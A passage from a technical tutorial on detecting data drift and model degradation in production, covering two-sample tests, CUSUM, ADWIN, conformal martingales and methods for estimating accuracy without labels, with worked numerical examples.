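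In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) monitored 14 columns of census data for 30 simulated days on which nothing changed, using ten bins per column and a cut-off of 0.2. The index raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, on about 12 days with 150 records, on 1.6 days with 200, and on none with 300 or more. The formula explains this result. When the reference sample is much larger than the window, an unchanged column has an average index of about (r − 1)/m, which is 0.18 for ten bins and 50 records, so at least one of 14 such columns is almost certain to exceed 0.2.

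du Pisanie and colleagues give a recipe that works for any measure of this kind: draw many artificial windows of the right size from the reference shares, calculate the measure on each, and use the value that only 5% of them exceed. This treats the reference shares as exact, so it suits a large reference sample.

The index also depends on the number and width of the bins. Operators usually set them so that each holds an equal part of the reference sample. If a bin is empty in one batch, the logarithm is infinite. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for spotting unusual ship movements, avoids this by treating every share as at least one in a million. But if a bin held 10% of the reference sample and is now empty, it adds 1.15 to the index under that rule, far above any customary threshold. When some categories are rare, Ba recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a related measure that stays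 finite.

### Testing inputs or outputs

A model's predictions can reveal a label shift even when the model makes many mistakes. Suppose the clinic's classifier calls 5% of colds and 80% of flu cases "flu". Then

share predicted as flu = 0.05 × share of colds + 0.80 × share of flu.

When true flu cases rise from 5% to 30% of patients, predicted flu cases rise from 8.75% to 27.5%. The prediction rates must change whenever the true rates do, unless the classifier predicts flu for the same share of patients with flu as without it. With more than two classes, the corresponding condition is that the confusion matrix, the table of predicted against true classes, has an inverse. Lipton, Wang and Smola named this method black-box shift detection in 2018 because it uses only the model's outputs. The method assumes that the change is a label shift, as *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment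 Without Labels* (2025) notes.

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, tested whether it also works when that assumption fails. They used handwritten digits and small photographs from CIFAR-10, and altered the test images in ten ways, including adding noise, rotating and shifting images, removing examples of one class, and making tiny changes designed to fool the network. They varied the share of images affected and repeated each experiment on five random splits of the data. The table shows the share of shifts that each method detected at the 5% level, by number of test images.

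| What they compared | Test | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | KS on each pixel | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Softmax probabilities | KS on each class | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Predicted classes | Chi-squared | 0.22 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Raw pixels | Old-versus-new classifier | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Raw pixels | MMD | 0.28 | 0.55 | not run |

The softmax probabilities worked best, although most of the shifts were not label shifts. Reducing them to the predicted class lost much of the signal, so operators have good reason to store confidences as well as predictions. But faint noise went undetected in 90% of trials, even with 10,000 images. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also hard to detect. A quarter of them were detected with 100 images, and about half with 1,000. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a study of models for tabular data,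 still uses the KS test on softmax probabilities as a baseline.

### An update on 137 million rows

In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2018 tests on raw pixels. At the largest sample sizes, their results for both KS and MMD were within 0.007 of the original figures. They did not repeat the tests on softmax probabilities, so their replication supports only the figures for inputs.

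They then tried five tests on about 137.5 million rows from the recommendation system of Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. They gave every row an artificial yes-or-no label and, partway through the stream, began to change the rule that set it. The strong version of the change flipped 5 to 10% of all labels, and the weak version flipped less than 0.6%. They split the stream into 50 batches and compared each with a fixed reference sample. The tests could detect the change because the label was one of the eleven columns they compared. If that column had held an unaltered model's predictions instead, the tests would not have detected the new rule.

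The KS test on each column raised an alarm on every batch, before and after the change, because of two columns of identification numbers, one with about 5.9 million different values. The researchers had taken the first 10,000 rows of the reference table and the first 20,000 of each batch, and these happened to contain different identifiers. In those columns the KS statistic D was about 0.20 whether or not the rule had changed, compared with about 0.06 in the altered label.

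MMD with random Fourier features did much better. In the strong version, it flagged 80.4% of the altered batches and 3.2% of the unaltered ones, and took about 2.7 seconds per batch. Exact MMD took 36 seconds, even though it used only 3,000 rows per batch, and flagged 98% of the unaltered batches. The comparison favours the faster method, because the researchers set its threshold using 29 unaltered batches and left the other tests at their defaults. But a better threshold would not have made the KS test work, because its statistic did not rise with the size of the change. In the weak version, the faster method detected no changes.

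The test's false alarms came from a batch that did differ from the reference data. Its product collections were 19% larger on average, and its similarity scores were 11 to 13% lower. The alarms counted as false because the researchers had not altered the batch.

### Very many requests

With enough data, a two-sample test detects differences too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank where men make up 50% of the first 100,000 customers and 50.5% of the next 100,000. A KS test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so the change is highly significant, but the stability index is only 0.0001.

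Rabanser and colleagues also detected a shift between the original training and test images of the handwritten digits, which people had treated as interchangeable. The old-versus-new classifier picked out the sixes, which lean slightly further to the right in the training images. The difference was far larger than chance would explain, with a p-value below one in a billion, but it did not noticeably harm the model.

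The usual remedy is to require a minimum size of change as well as a small p-value. *Harbormaster* flags a column when the stability index reaches 0.25, or when it reaches 0.1 and the KS test is significant. Du Pisanie and colleagues discuss alternatives that are easier to explain to managers. One is the overlap, the sum of the smaller of the two shares in each band. In the shop's example it is 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.40 = 0.80, so 80% of the two distributions coincide. Another is the largest relative change in any band, which the operator compares with a tolerance chosen in advance. For the shop it is 150%, in the low band. The measure's main weakness is its sensitivity to small groups like this one.

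Setting a minimum size for changes can mean missing one that affects only a few customers. The right minimum also depends on how a change affects the model's errors, which none of these distances measures.

### Very many features

Testing many columns causes false alarms even in small samples. At the 5% level, a test on one unchanged column raises an alarm one time in twenty. With 14 independent unchanged columns, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%, and with 100 it is over 99%. Repeating a single test every hour causes the same problem.

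The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100 columns, a column raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.0005. This keeps the probability of any false alarm below 5%, no matter how the columns depend on one another, but it makes real changes harder to detect. For the KS test to reach significance, the gap D has to be about 1.5 times as large, or each batch about 2.25 times as large.

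Singh reports that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the paper's tables list identical counts with and without it. The supposedly uncorrected KS test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30. Independent tests on 14 columns would raise one on about 15 days in 30, so the software may already have applied a correction.

Ba uses the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which is less strict. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its rank times 0.05/K, and flags the columns for that p-value and all those before it. If the tests are independent, on average no more than 5% of the flagged columns are false alarms. The procedure suits an operator who wants a list of columns to inspect, but not one who wakes an engineer for every alarm.

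Running one test on all the columns together avoids the problem and can also detect changes in how columns relate. Suppose the shop's long e-mails used to come from businesses and now come from private customers, while the overall mix of lengths and the overall mix of customers stay the same. No test on a single column can detect that change. In *Feature Shift Localization Network* (2025), methods that looked at one column at a time failed entirely when only the correlations changed.

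But a joint test may overlook a change in one column among many. When Singh raised the ages in the census data by up to 20 years, MMD with default settings detected almost nothing, whereas the KS test detected the largest change on up to 90% of days. A joint test also doesn't show which column changed. Operators with the resources for both can run a joint test alongside corrected tests on the most important columns. Testing average confidence alone needs no correction for multiple columns, but it misses any change that leaves that average steady.

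### Choosing the reference sample

A reference sample can stay fixed or move forward with time. Suppose the share of high-confidence e-mails falls from 0.60 to 0.40 over twenty weeks, one percentage point a week. Comparing each week with the one before may never raise an alarm, because the weekly change is so small. Comparing each week with a fixed sample from before the decline will eventually raise an alarm, but it will then raise one every week, even if the new customers stay and the model handles their e-mails well. An operator can use both samples and replace the fixed one only after checking some labels.

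The reference sample also has to be large enough. With ten bins and 100 reference requests, the 5% threshold for the stability index cannot fall below 0.17, no matter how many requests the window contains, because a larger window does not reduce the uncertainty from the reference sample.

Operators should draw both batches the same way. They can compare Sunday night with earlier Sunday nights, sample at random instead of taking the first rows of a table, and leave out identification numbers. To allow for ordinary variation between days, they can also follow Pullu and colleagues, who compared a series of healthy windows with the reference sample and set the threshold near the top of the resulting distances. Thirty windows are too few to guarantee a false alarm rate of 1%, and a fault already present in these windows would raise the threshold and become harder to detect.

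## How can an alarm be fast without too many false alarms?

An operator who runs a two-sample test at the 5% level every hour on healthy data will get 1.2 false alarms a day on average. If the hours are independent, the probability of at least one is 71% on the first day and more than 99.9% within a week. A stricter level only postpones the first false alarm. At 0.1%, it comes after 1,000 hours on average, or about six weeks.

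In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a common method for monitoring a language model that grades another model's answers. The method compares recent grades with human ones and repeats a test at the 5% significance level each time a new grade arrives. It raised an alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of 60 alarms came before the change.

### False alarms and detection delay

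The false alarm rate is how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed. Operators often quote its inverse, the average time between false alarms, which statisticians call the average run length. Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm it sets off. Raising a monitor's threshold makes false alarms rarer but lengthens the delay.

The average time to a false alarm can hide a high chance of an early one. If a monitor has an even chance of raising a false alarm in its first hour and otherwise waits 2,000 hours, the average is still about 1,000 hours. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on the probability of a false alarm by any given time.

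Operators can also limit the probability that a false alarm ever occurs, for example to 1%. In *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) consider this appropriate when false alarms have unacceptable consequences, and consider controlling the average run length appropriate when occasional false alarms are tolerable. Limiting the probability often makes detection slower, according to *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026).

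### Control charts

Walter Shewhart invented the control chart at Bell Labs in the 1920s to monitor manufacturing. To monitor a model's confidence with one, an operator calculates the mean and standard deviation of hourly average confidence over a period when the model worked normally, then sets limits three standard deviations above and below the mean. Any hourly average outside the limits triggers an alarm.

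Suppose the shop's hourly average is normally 0.88 with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the limits are 0.85 and 0.91. If the hourly averages follow a normal distribution, chance alone takes one below 0.85 about once in 741 hours, and outside either limit about once in 370. A collapse to 0.74 sets off the alarm in the first hour. A fall to 0.86 is still within the limits, so the alarm goes off only when the usual variation takes an hourly average below 0.85. That would happen in about one hour in six, so the alarm would take 6.3 hours on average. The chart is slow to detect small falls because it checks each hour without taking earlier low hours into account.

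### CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence from successive hours. The Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954. To detect a fall, the operator starts with a total C₀ = 0 and updates it each hour, with xₙ for that hour's average confidence:

Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + (0.88 − xₙ) − 0.005).

The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a limit, here 0.05. Subtracting the allowance of 0.005 pulls the total back towards zero in normal hours. The total can't go below zero, so a month of good hours can't offset a later fall. If confidence drops to 0.86, the alarm comes in the fourth hour:

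| Hour after the fall | Average confidence | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.045 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.015 | 0.060 |

The allowance is 0.5 standard deviations and the limit is 5. If the values are independent and normally distributed, false alarms come 931 hours (about 39 days) apart on average, based on average run lengths published by SAS, a maker of statistical software. Adding a second total to detect rises reduces this to 465 hours (about 19 days).

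The next table compares the average number of hours until an alarm for CUSUM and for a control chart with only the lower limit.

| True average confidence | Control chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 0.88 (no change) | 741 | 931 |
| 0.875 | 161 | 38 |
| 0.87 | 44 | 10 |
| 0.86 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 0.85 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 0.84 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

The control chart is slightly faster at detecting large, sudden falls, and CUSUM is much faster at detecting small, lasting ones. CUSUM is also faster for a slow decline. If confidence drops by 0.001 an hour with no other variation, CUSUM raises an alarm in the 15th hour, when confidence is 0.865, and the control chart raises one in the 31st. Bourazas (2026) notes in the university lecture *Statistical Process Control* that operators often run both, although two monitors give more false alarms than either alone.

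The best allowance is half the fall that the operator most wants to detect, or 0.005 for a fall from 0.88 to 0.87. Hourly averages below the midpoint, 0.875, are more likely if the true mean is 0.87 than if it is still 0.88, so they add to the total. Averages above the midpoint are more likely if the mean is still 0.88, so they reduce the total. As Bourazas explains, Moustakides proved in 1986 that no other method with the same average run length detects a fall of that size sooner.

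The limit determines how often false alarms occur. With the allowance k and the limit h in standard deviations, and b = 2k(h + 1.166), a useful approximation is

average run length ≈ (exp(b) − b − 1) / (2k²).

For the shop this gives 938 hours, close to the tabulated 931. The limit is in the exponent, so raising it slightly makes false alarms much rarer. Raising it from 0.05 to 0.06 extends the average time between false alarms to 2,553 hours, while the average delay after a fall to 0.86 grows only from 4.0 to 4.7 hours.

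These figures are sensitive to errors in the normal mean. If the operator sets the mean at 0.88 but the true value is 0.8775, the average time between false alarms drops from 931 hours to 142. An error of that size is quite likely with only 16 hours of reference data, because the standard error is then 0.0025.

CUSUM also helps engineers estimate when confidence began to fall. The fall probably began just after the total was last at zero, so they can look for a software release around that time.

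### ADWIN

CUSUM requires the operator to choose a normal mean and a size of fall in advance. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs neither. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to choose its own window length from the data. After each new value, the algorithm does the following:

1. Add the value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part, at each possible point in turn.
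3. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, drop the oldest values and check again.

The window therefore grows while the data are stable and shrinks after a change. For values between 0 and 1, with n₀ older and n₁ newer values and n = n₀ + n₁, the threshold is

ε = √(ln(4n/δ) / (2m)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁.

Here δ is the highest acceptable probability of a false cut at each step. The probability of at least one false cut over the whole stream can be much higher.

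Suppose the shop gets 400 e-mails an hour, the window already holds 100,000 confidences, and δ is 0.002. ADWIN detects a fall of 0.17 after about 330 new e-mails, or 50 minutes. A fall of 0.02 takes about 32,000 e-mails, or 80 hours, because the threshold has to work for any distribution between 0 and 1. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2, a version of the threshold that uses the measured variance reduces the delay to about 13 hours, which is still three times as long as with CUSUM.

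ADWIN is most useful when operators don't know how fast confidence will fall. During a slow decline, its window grows until the older and newer readings differ enough to trigger a cut, which drops the older ones. The lower level then becomes the new baseline. A long decline can therefore cause a series of small cuts, and an operator who looks only at the latest one will underestimate the total fall.

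### Betting against "no change"

*Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017) criticises CUSUM for its strong assumptions about the data before and after a change. Newer tests replace these assumptions with a bet that the data have changed. They are called anytime-valid because the limit on false alarms holds however often the operator looks.

An imaginary gambler starts with €1 and, before each request, bets on how the model's confidence will rank among all its confidence scores so far. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so at fair odds the gambler can't expect to make money. Large winnings are therefore evidence of a change.

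The rank gives a p-value, which is the share of confidences so far that are lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. A small p-value means unusually low confidence. One possible bet on low confidence multiplies the capital by 1.5 − p. A p-value of 0.1 multiplies it by 1.4, and a p-value of 0.9 by 0.6. If nothing has changed, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average multiplier is 1. If confidence collapses and every new request has a p-value of 0.1, the capital passes €100 after 14 requests. In practice, growth slows because the low confidences are added to the comparison, which makes later ones less unusual.

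The alarm goes off when the capital reaches a threshold c. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the guarantee:

P(capital ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c, if nothing has changed.

Suppose many gamblers each start with €1, play a fair game without borrowing, and stop if they reach €100. Their average capital cannot exceed €1, so at most 1% of them can reach €100. An alarm threshold of 100 therefore keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1%. A process that stays the same on average, like a gambler's capital, is called a martingale, and one that uses these ranks is a conformal test martingale.

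The gambler needn't know in advance whether confidence will rise or fall. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) divided the starting capital equally among three accounts, one that bet on small p-values, one that bet on large p-values and one that didn't bet. Before each bet, they took 1% from every account and shared the total equally among the three, so that an account with a long losing streak still had money to bet when a change came.

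They tested the method on models that predict the quality ratings of wines. After 1,000 white wines, the data switched to red ones. With a threshold of 100, the median delay over 1,000 runs depended heavily on which number the gambler bet on:

| Number used for the ranking | Median delay (wines) |
|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest training wine | 29 |
| Neural network's error, with its sign | 55 |
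| Neural network's error, without its sign | 88 |
| Support vector model's error, with its sign | 156 |
| Support vector model's error, without its sign | 720 |

The fastest measure doesn't use the ratings at all, so it would work without labels. The errors do require labels.

A basic martingale takes longer to detect a change the longer the data has been healthy, because the gambler gradually loses money on healthy data and has to win it back after the change. Vovk and colleagues therefore also tried a version of CUSUM, which divides the current capital by its lowest earlier value. The Shiryaev-Roberts method instead adds up the ratios of the current capital to every earlier value. Both methods eventually raise a false alarm, but with an alarm threshold of c, this takes at least c requests on average.

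Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved that even these versions can be much slower than necessary. They start a new bet at every request, so that at least one bet begins close to the change and carries no earlier losses. In a simulation where the average rose by 1.2 standard deviations, their method was up to about 350 times faster than a basic martingale, with the biggest gains when the change came late. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas preserve the limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm by giving the bets weights that add up to no more than 1. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that taking the best of many bets instead would break this limit.

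### WATCH and harmless shifts

A standard conformal martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change, such as a hospital admitting more young adults whose outcomes its model predicts well. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) presents a weighted version that adjusts for such changes.

WATCH runs two martingales, one of which uses only the inputs, not labels. When this one detects a shift, WATCH trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become. The main martingale then gives more weight to earlier cases of the kinds that have become more common when it ranks the model's latest error. If young adults become three times as common, each earlier young adult counts three times as much. The main martingale raises an alarm if the errors still look unusual, either because the relation between inputs and answers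 has changed or because the new inputs are too unfamiliar for the weights to correct. This martingale needs labels, so late labels delay its alarms.

In one experiment, the researchers changed the mix of people in a survey of medical spending after 500 of 3,000 test cases. The model's prediction ranges still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, so no alarm was necessary. On average over 200 runs, the standard martingale crossed the alarm threshold, but the weighted one did not. The researchers also brightened some of the photographs in CIFAR-10. Only the standard martingale raised an alarm when they mildly brightened fewer than half the images, but both raised one when they applied the strongest brightening to 70% of the images.

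The researchers then changed the relation between inputs and answers and compared WATCH with a method that directly tracks how often the true value falls outside the prediction range. They set the probability of ever raising a false alarm at 1% for both methods. The average delays, in labelled cases over 200 runs, were:

| Data | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Tracking misses directly |
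|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

Adjusting for harmless shifts therefore barely slowed detection, and both martingales were more than three times as fast as tracking misses. The advantage was smaller when the methods limited the average run length instead. Shiryaev-Roberts with weights took 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for the rival method. The two nearly tied on the second dataset, bicycle rentals.

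The guarantee for WATCH requires the weights to be exactly right, but in practice a classifier estimates them. Prinster and colleagues leave the effect of approximate weights to future work. They also corrected an error in the original theory, which had omitted the necessary condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The correction does not affect the experiments.

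### Daily cycles, dependence and window length

Control charts and CUSUM have their stated false alarm rates only if healthy values vary independently around a fixed mean. Standard conformal martingales assume that healthy data is equally likely to arrive in any order. Daily cycles violate both assumptions.

Suppose the shop's average confidence is 0.90 by day and 0.86 by night, when more messages come from abroad. The overall mean is still 0.88, but CUSUM would raise an alarm in the fourth hour of every night. Including the cycle in the standard deviation would raise it to about 0.022 and lower the control chart's limit to 0.81, so the chart would probably miss a serious daytime fall to 0.83. A conformal martingale based on confidence could grow every night because of the run of low ranks, so its false alarm probability could exceed 1%.

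The usual remedy is to subtract the normal value for that hour of the week before testing. A week has 168 hours, so four weeks of history give only four values for each hour. Estimating separate effects for the hour and the weekday needs less data but assumes that Saturdays have the same daily pattern as Mondays. Neither adjustment covers holidays, which need their own baseline. Martin, Satterthwaite and Barnett (2026), in *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection*, removed weekday effects from smartphone data on 41 adolescents and young adults before looking for changes in their movements.

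Successive hours may also be similar for other reasons, such as a marketing campaign that lasts all afternoon. Bourazas considers a CUSUM with an average run length of 200 for independent values. If half of each deviation carries over to the next value, the average run length drops to 38. The standard remedy is to predict each value from the previous one and run CUSUM on the prediction errors. But the predictions soon adapt to a lasting fall, so in this case a fall of 0.02 produces an error of 0.02 in the first hour and only 0.01 in each later hour.

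Overlapping windows are also dependent, because they share data. To set their threshold, Martin and colleagues simulated 1,000 healthy datasets, ran the monitor on each for 7 or 14 days and recorded the most extreme result from each run. They chose the threshold that only 10% of those results crossed, to give a 10% chance of a false alarm in any such period. On new simulated data, the false alarm rate was close to the intended one, whereas the Bonferroni correction was too strict and missed more real changes. An operator with a long record of healthy traffic could do the same with stored weeks, which already contain the cycles and dependence.

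The length of the production window affects both noise and delay. If individual confidences have a standard deviation of 0.2 and are independent, the average over n requests has a standard deviation of 0.2/√n. With 400 e-mails an hour, a control chart with only a lower limit would perform as follows, assuming that the fall begins at the start of a window:

| Window | Lower limit | Average delay, fall to 0.86 | Delay, fall to 0.74 | Average time between false alarms |
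|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0.82 | 11 hours | 15 minutes | 8 days |
| 1 hour | 0.85 | 6.3 hours | 1 hour | 31 days |
| 1 day | 0.874 | 1 day | 1 day | 2 years |

Short windows are best for detecting a collapse in confidence, but a single short window contains too little evidence of a small fall. Combining short windows with CUSUM avoids much of this problem because CUSUM's running total keeps evidence from earlier windows. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* points out that a monitor may miss the change altogether if it discards earlier evidence.

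Windows of a fixed duration also contain fewer requests at night. With a quarter of the usual traffic, the standard deviation of a window's average doubles. In an example by Bourazas, doubling the standard deviation cuts CUSUM's average run length from 200 to about 15, even though the mean hasn't changed. The operator can divide each deviation by the standard deviation expected for that number of requests, or close a window after every 400 requests instead of every hour. Windows with a fixed number of requests keep the noise constant, but they take longer to fill when traffic is light. If requests stop arriving, the window never closes and no alarm goes off.

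## How much accuracy has been lost when correct answers are not yet known?

After an alarm, the operator needs to estimate how many more answers are wrong, even if the labels won't arrive for weeks. Suppose an insurer's classifier decides whether to pay a claim at once or send it to an investigator. On a labelled reference sample, it was right 90% of the time and had an average confidence of 0.93. This week its average confidence is 0.83, and nobody will know the correct decisions for two months. Three simple methods estimate this week's accuracy at 0.83, 0.80 and 0.76.

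### Average confidence

The simplest estimate is the average confidence itself. With c₁ to cₙ for the confidences of n requests,

estimated accuracy = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n.

For the insurer, the estimated accuracy is 0.83. The method assumes that the model is calibrated on the new data, meaning that it is right on about 80% of the claims to which it assigns a confidence of 0.8. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, under this assumption, the estimate is right on average and becomes more precise as requests accumulate.

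They also worked out its margin of error. If each answer is like the toss of a coin whose chance of heads is cᵢ, the standard deviation of the accuracy is

√(Σ cᵢ(1 − cᵢ)) / n.

For 500 claims with an average confidence of 0.83, the standard error is at most 0.017, so a 95% interval extends at most 3.3 percentage points either way. In simulations with calibrated confidences, such intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time. But they account only for chance, not for miscalibration, and the insurer's classifier was already overconfident by three percentage points on the reference sample.

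### Difference of confidences

The difference of confidences (DoC) corrects for overconfidence on the reference sample by subtracting the fall in confidence from the reference accuracy:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (reference confidence − current confidence).

For the insurer, the estimated accuracy is 0.90 − (0.93 − 0.83) = 0.80. The method assumes that confidence still exceeds accuracy by 0.03.

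DoC can be more accurate than average confidence even if the gap changes. If the current gap is g, average confidence is wrong by |g| and DoC by |g − 0.03|, so DoC is closer whenever g is above 0.015. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues unnecessarily require the model to become even more overconfident. If the gap instead shrinks to 0.02, DoC is wrong by 0.01 and average confidence by 0.02.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) also tests a version that learns how far accuracy falls for a given fall in confidence. An engineer alters copies of labelled data, for example by blurring images, and fits a line relating the fall in accuracy to the fall in confidence. If accuracy fell 1.5 times as far as confidence on the copies, the insurer's estimated accuracy would be 0.75.

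### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) counts low-confidence requests instead of averaging:

1. On the reference sample, find the threshold t for which the share of requests with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. In the production window, count the share of requests with confidence below t.
3. Use that share as the estimated error rate.

The insurer's classifier got 10% of the reference claims wrong, so ATC sets its threshold at the confidence that 10% of the reference claims fall below, say 0.70. This week 24% of claims are below 0.70, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 0.76. ATC assumes that the number of claims below the same threshold still matches the number of errors after the data change, even if they aren't the same claims.

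An operator can set the threshold on entropy instead of top probability, but with two classes this makes no difference because both rank the claims in the same order.

### Why the estimates disagree

Each estimate implies a different gap between confidence and accuracy this week:

| Method | Estimated accuracy | Implied gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 0.83 | 0 |
| Difference of confidences | 0.80 | 0.03 |
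| ATC | 0.76 | 0.07 |

Average confidence and DoC always differ by the reference gap. ATC can differ from both by any amount, because it depends on how many claims cross the threshold, not on how far their confidence falls. Suppose the 10% of claims below the 0.70 threshold keep an average confidence of 0.60, while the average for the rest drops from 0.97 to 0.86 without any of them crossing the threshold. Overall average confidence is still 0.83, but ATC now estimates 0.90.

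If a model is still calibrated after its confidence falls, ATC tends to underestimate its accuracy. ATC counts every additional low-confidence prediction as an error, even though the model may be right on half of them. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues found this in a simulation where confidence stayed calibrated while accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Their settings imply an ATC estimate of about 0.81 for the fully shifted data.

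The insurer should therefore favour 0.83 if it has reason to think the model is still calibrated, and an estimate closer to 0.76 if overconfidence has grown, as it usually did in the image studies. It can also calculate all three estimates for past months whose labels have since arrived and see which came closest to the measured accuracy.

### Estimates from calibrated probabilities

Accuracy is a poor measure when one class is rare. Suppose a bank's model flags 20 of 1,000 card payments as fraud, with an average fraud probability of 0.70, and passes the other 980, with an average of 0.01. If these probabilities are calibrated, the expected numbers are:

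| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 20 × 0.70 = 14 | 980 × 0.01 = 9.8 |
| Honest | 20 × 0.30 = 6 | 980 × 0.99 = 970.2 |

The estimated accuracy is 98.4%, but a model that flagged no payments would score 97.6%. Precision, the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent, is 14/20, or 70%. Recall, the share of fraud that the model catches, is 14/23.8, or only 59%. F1, which combines the two, is 0.64.

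This method is confidence-based performance estimation (CBPE). For accuracy, it gives the same figure as average confidence. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence*, tested it on eight sets of tabular data, each with a test set from the original source and one from a shifted source. They drew 1,000 windows of 500 cases from each test set. The errors after the shift, in percentage points, included:

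| Data | True accuracy after the shift | Error, accuracy | Error, precision | Error, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College scorecard | 87.9% | 0.05 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Income | 81.3% | 1.7 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| Hypertension | 60.4% | 6.2 | 11.4 | 6.4 |
| ASSISTments (online tutoring) | 58.6% | 31.6 | 37.5 | 0.1 |

On the other four datasets, the error in estimated accuracy was below four points. The smallest errors are below what chance variation would produce in a single window, so overestimates and underestimates probably cancelled out in the averages.

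After the shift in the tutoring data, CBPE estimated accuracy at about 90%, when the true figure was 58.6%. Before the shift, the model had been almost perfectly calibrated and CBPE's error had been 0.01 points, so good results on reference data did not predict the later error.

*Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels* (Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer method that adapts the calibration to the shifted data before estimating performance. It is designed for binary classification on tabular data under covariate shift.

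### Importance weighting

Importance weighting starts from labelled reference cases and gives more weight to the kinds that have become more common. With w(x) for the weight of input x,

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

estimated accuracy = average of w(x) × (1 if the answer was correct, 0 if not).

Suppose 80% of the insurer's reference claims came through its website, where the classifier was right 92% of the time, and 20% came through its phone app, where it was right 82% of the time. This week, 60% of claims came through the app. The weights are 0.40/0.80 = 0.5 for website claims and 0.60/0.20 = 3 for app claims, and the estimated accuracy is 0.40 × 0.92 + 0.60 × 0.82 = 0.86.

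The method assumes covariate shift, and the reference sample must contain every kind of claim that now arrives. If claims start coming in by post and the sample has none, reweighting it can't make up for the missing examples. A pipeline fault can also make the estimates wrong, because a claim with corrupted values differs from earlier claims that really had those values.

Under label shift, the weights are instead the ratios of new to old class frequencies, which an operator can estimate from the model's predictions and confusion matrix. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) extends estimation to cases where the labels and some input columns change together, using a method that also identifies which columns changed.

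### The original tests of DoC and ATC

In 2021, Guillory and colleagues tested difference of confidences (DoC) on 12 ImageNet-trained networks, using six new image collections that included video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. Assuming accuracy hadn't changed gave estimates that were wrong by an average of 23 percentage points. Using average confidence as the estimate reduced this error to 9.2 points, plain DoC to 7.2, and DoC with a fitted line to 5.0.

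They also fitted lines to predict accuracy from several measures of distance between old and new images, including maximum mean discrepancy. Most of these measures beat average confidence on artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, but none did on the six collections. A formula fitted to blurred photographs may therefore fail to predict accuracy on sketches.

DoC failed on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that researchers selected because they fool classifiers. Accuracy there was 87 points lower on average. Even with the fitted line, DoC's estimate of accuracy had an error of 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for average confidence.

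A year later, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced ATC in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* and compared it with the other methods on images and text. The table shows some of the average errors, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the original data. ATC uses entropy here, and importance weighting groups the cases by confidence.

| Data and shift | Importance weighting | Average confidence | DoC | ATC |
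|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, newly collected images | 6.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 10.2 | 11.9 | 11.1 | 3.9 |
| Satellite images | 4.3 | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.3 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 27.0 | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, probably because its estimates were lower and these networks tend to become more overconfident under shift. But even ATC was off by more than 11 points when the new images showed subgroups missing from the training data.

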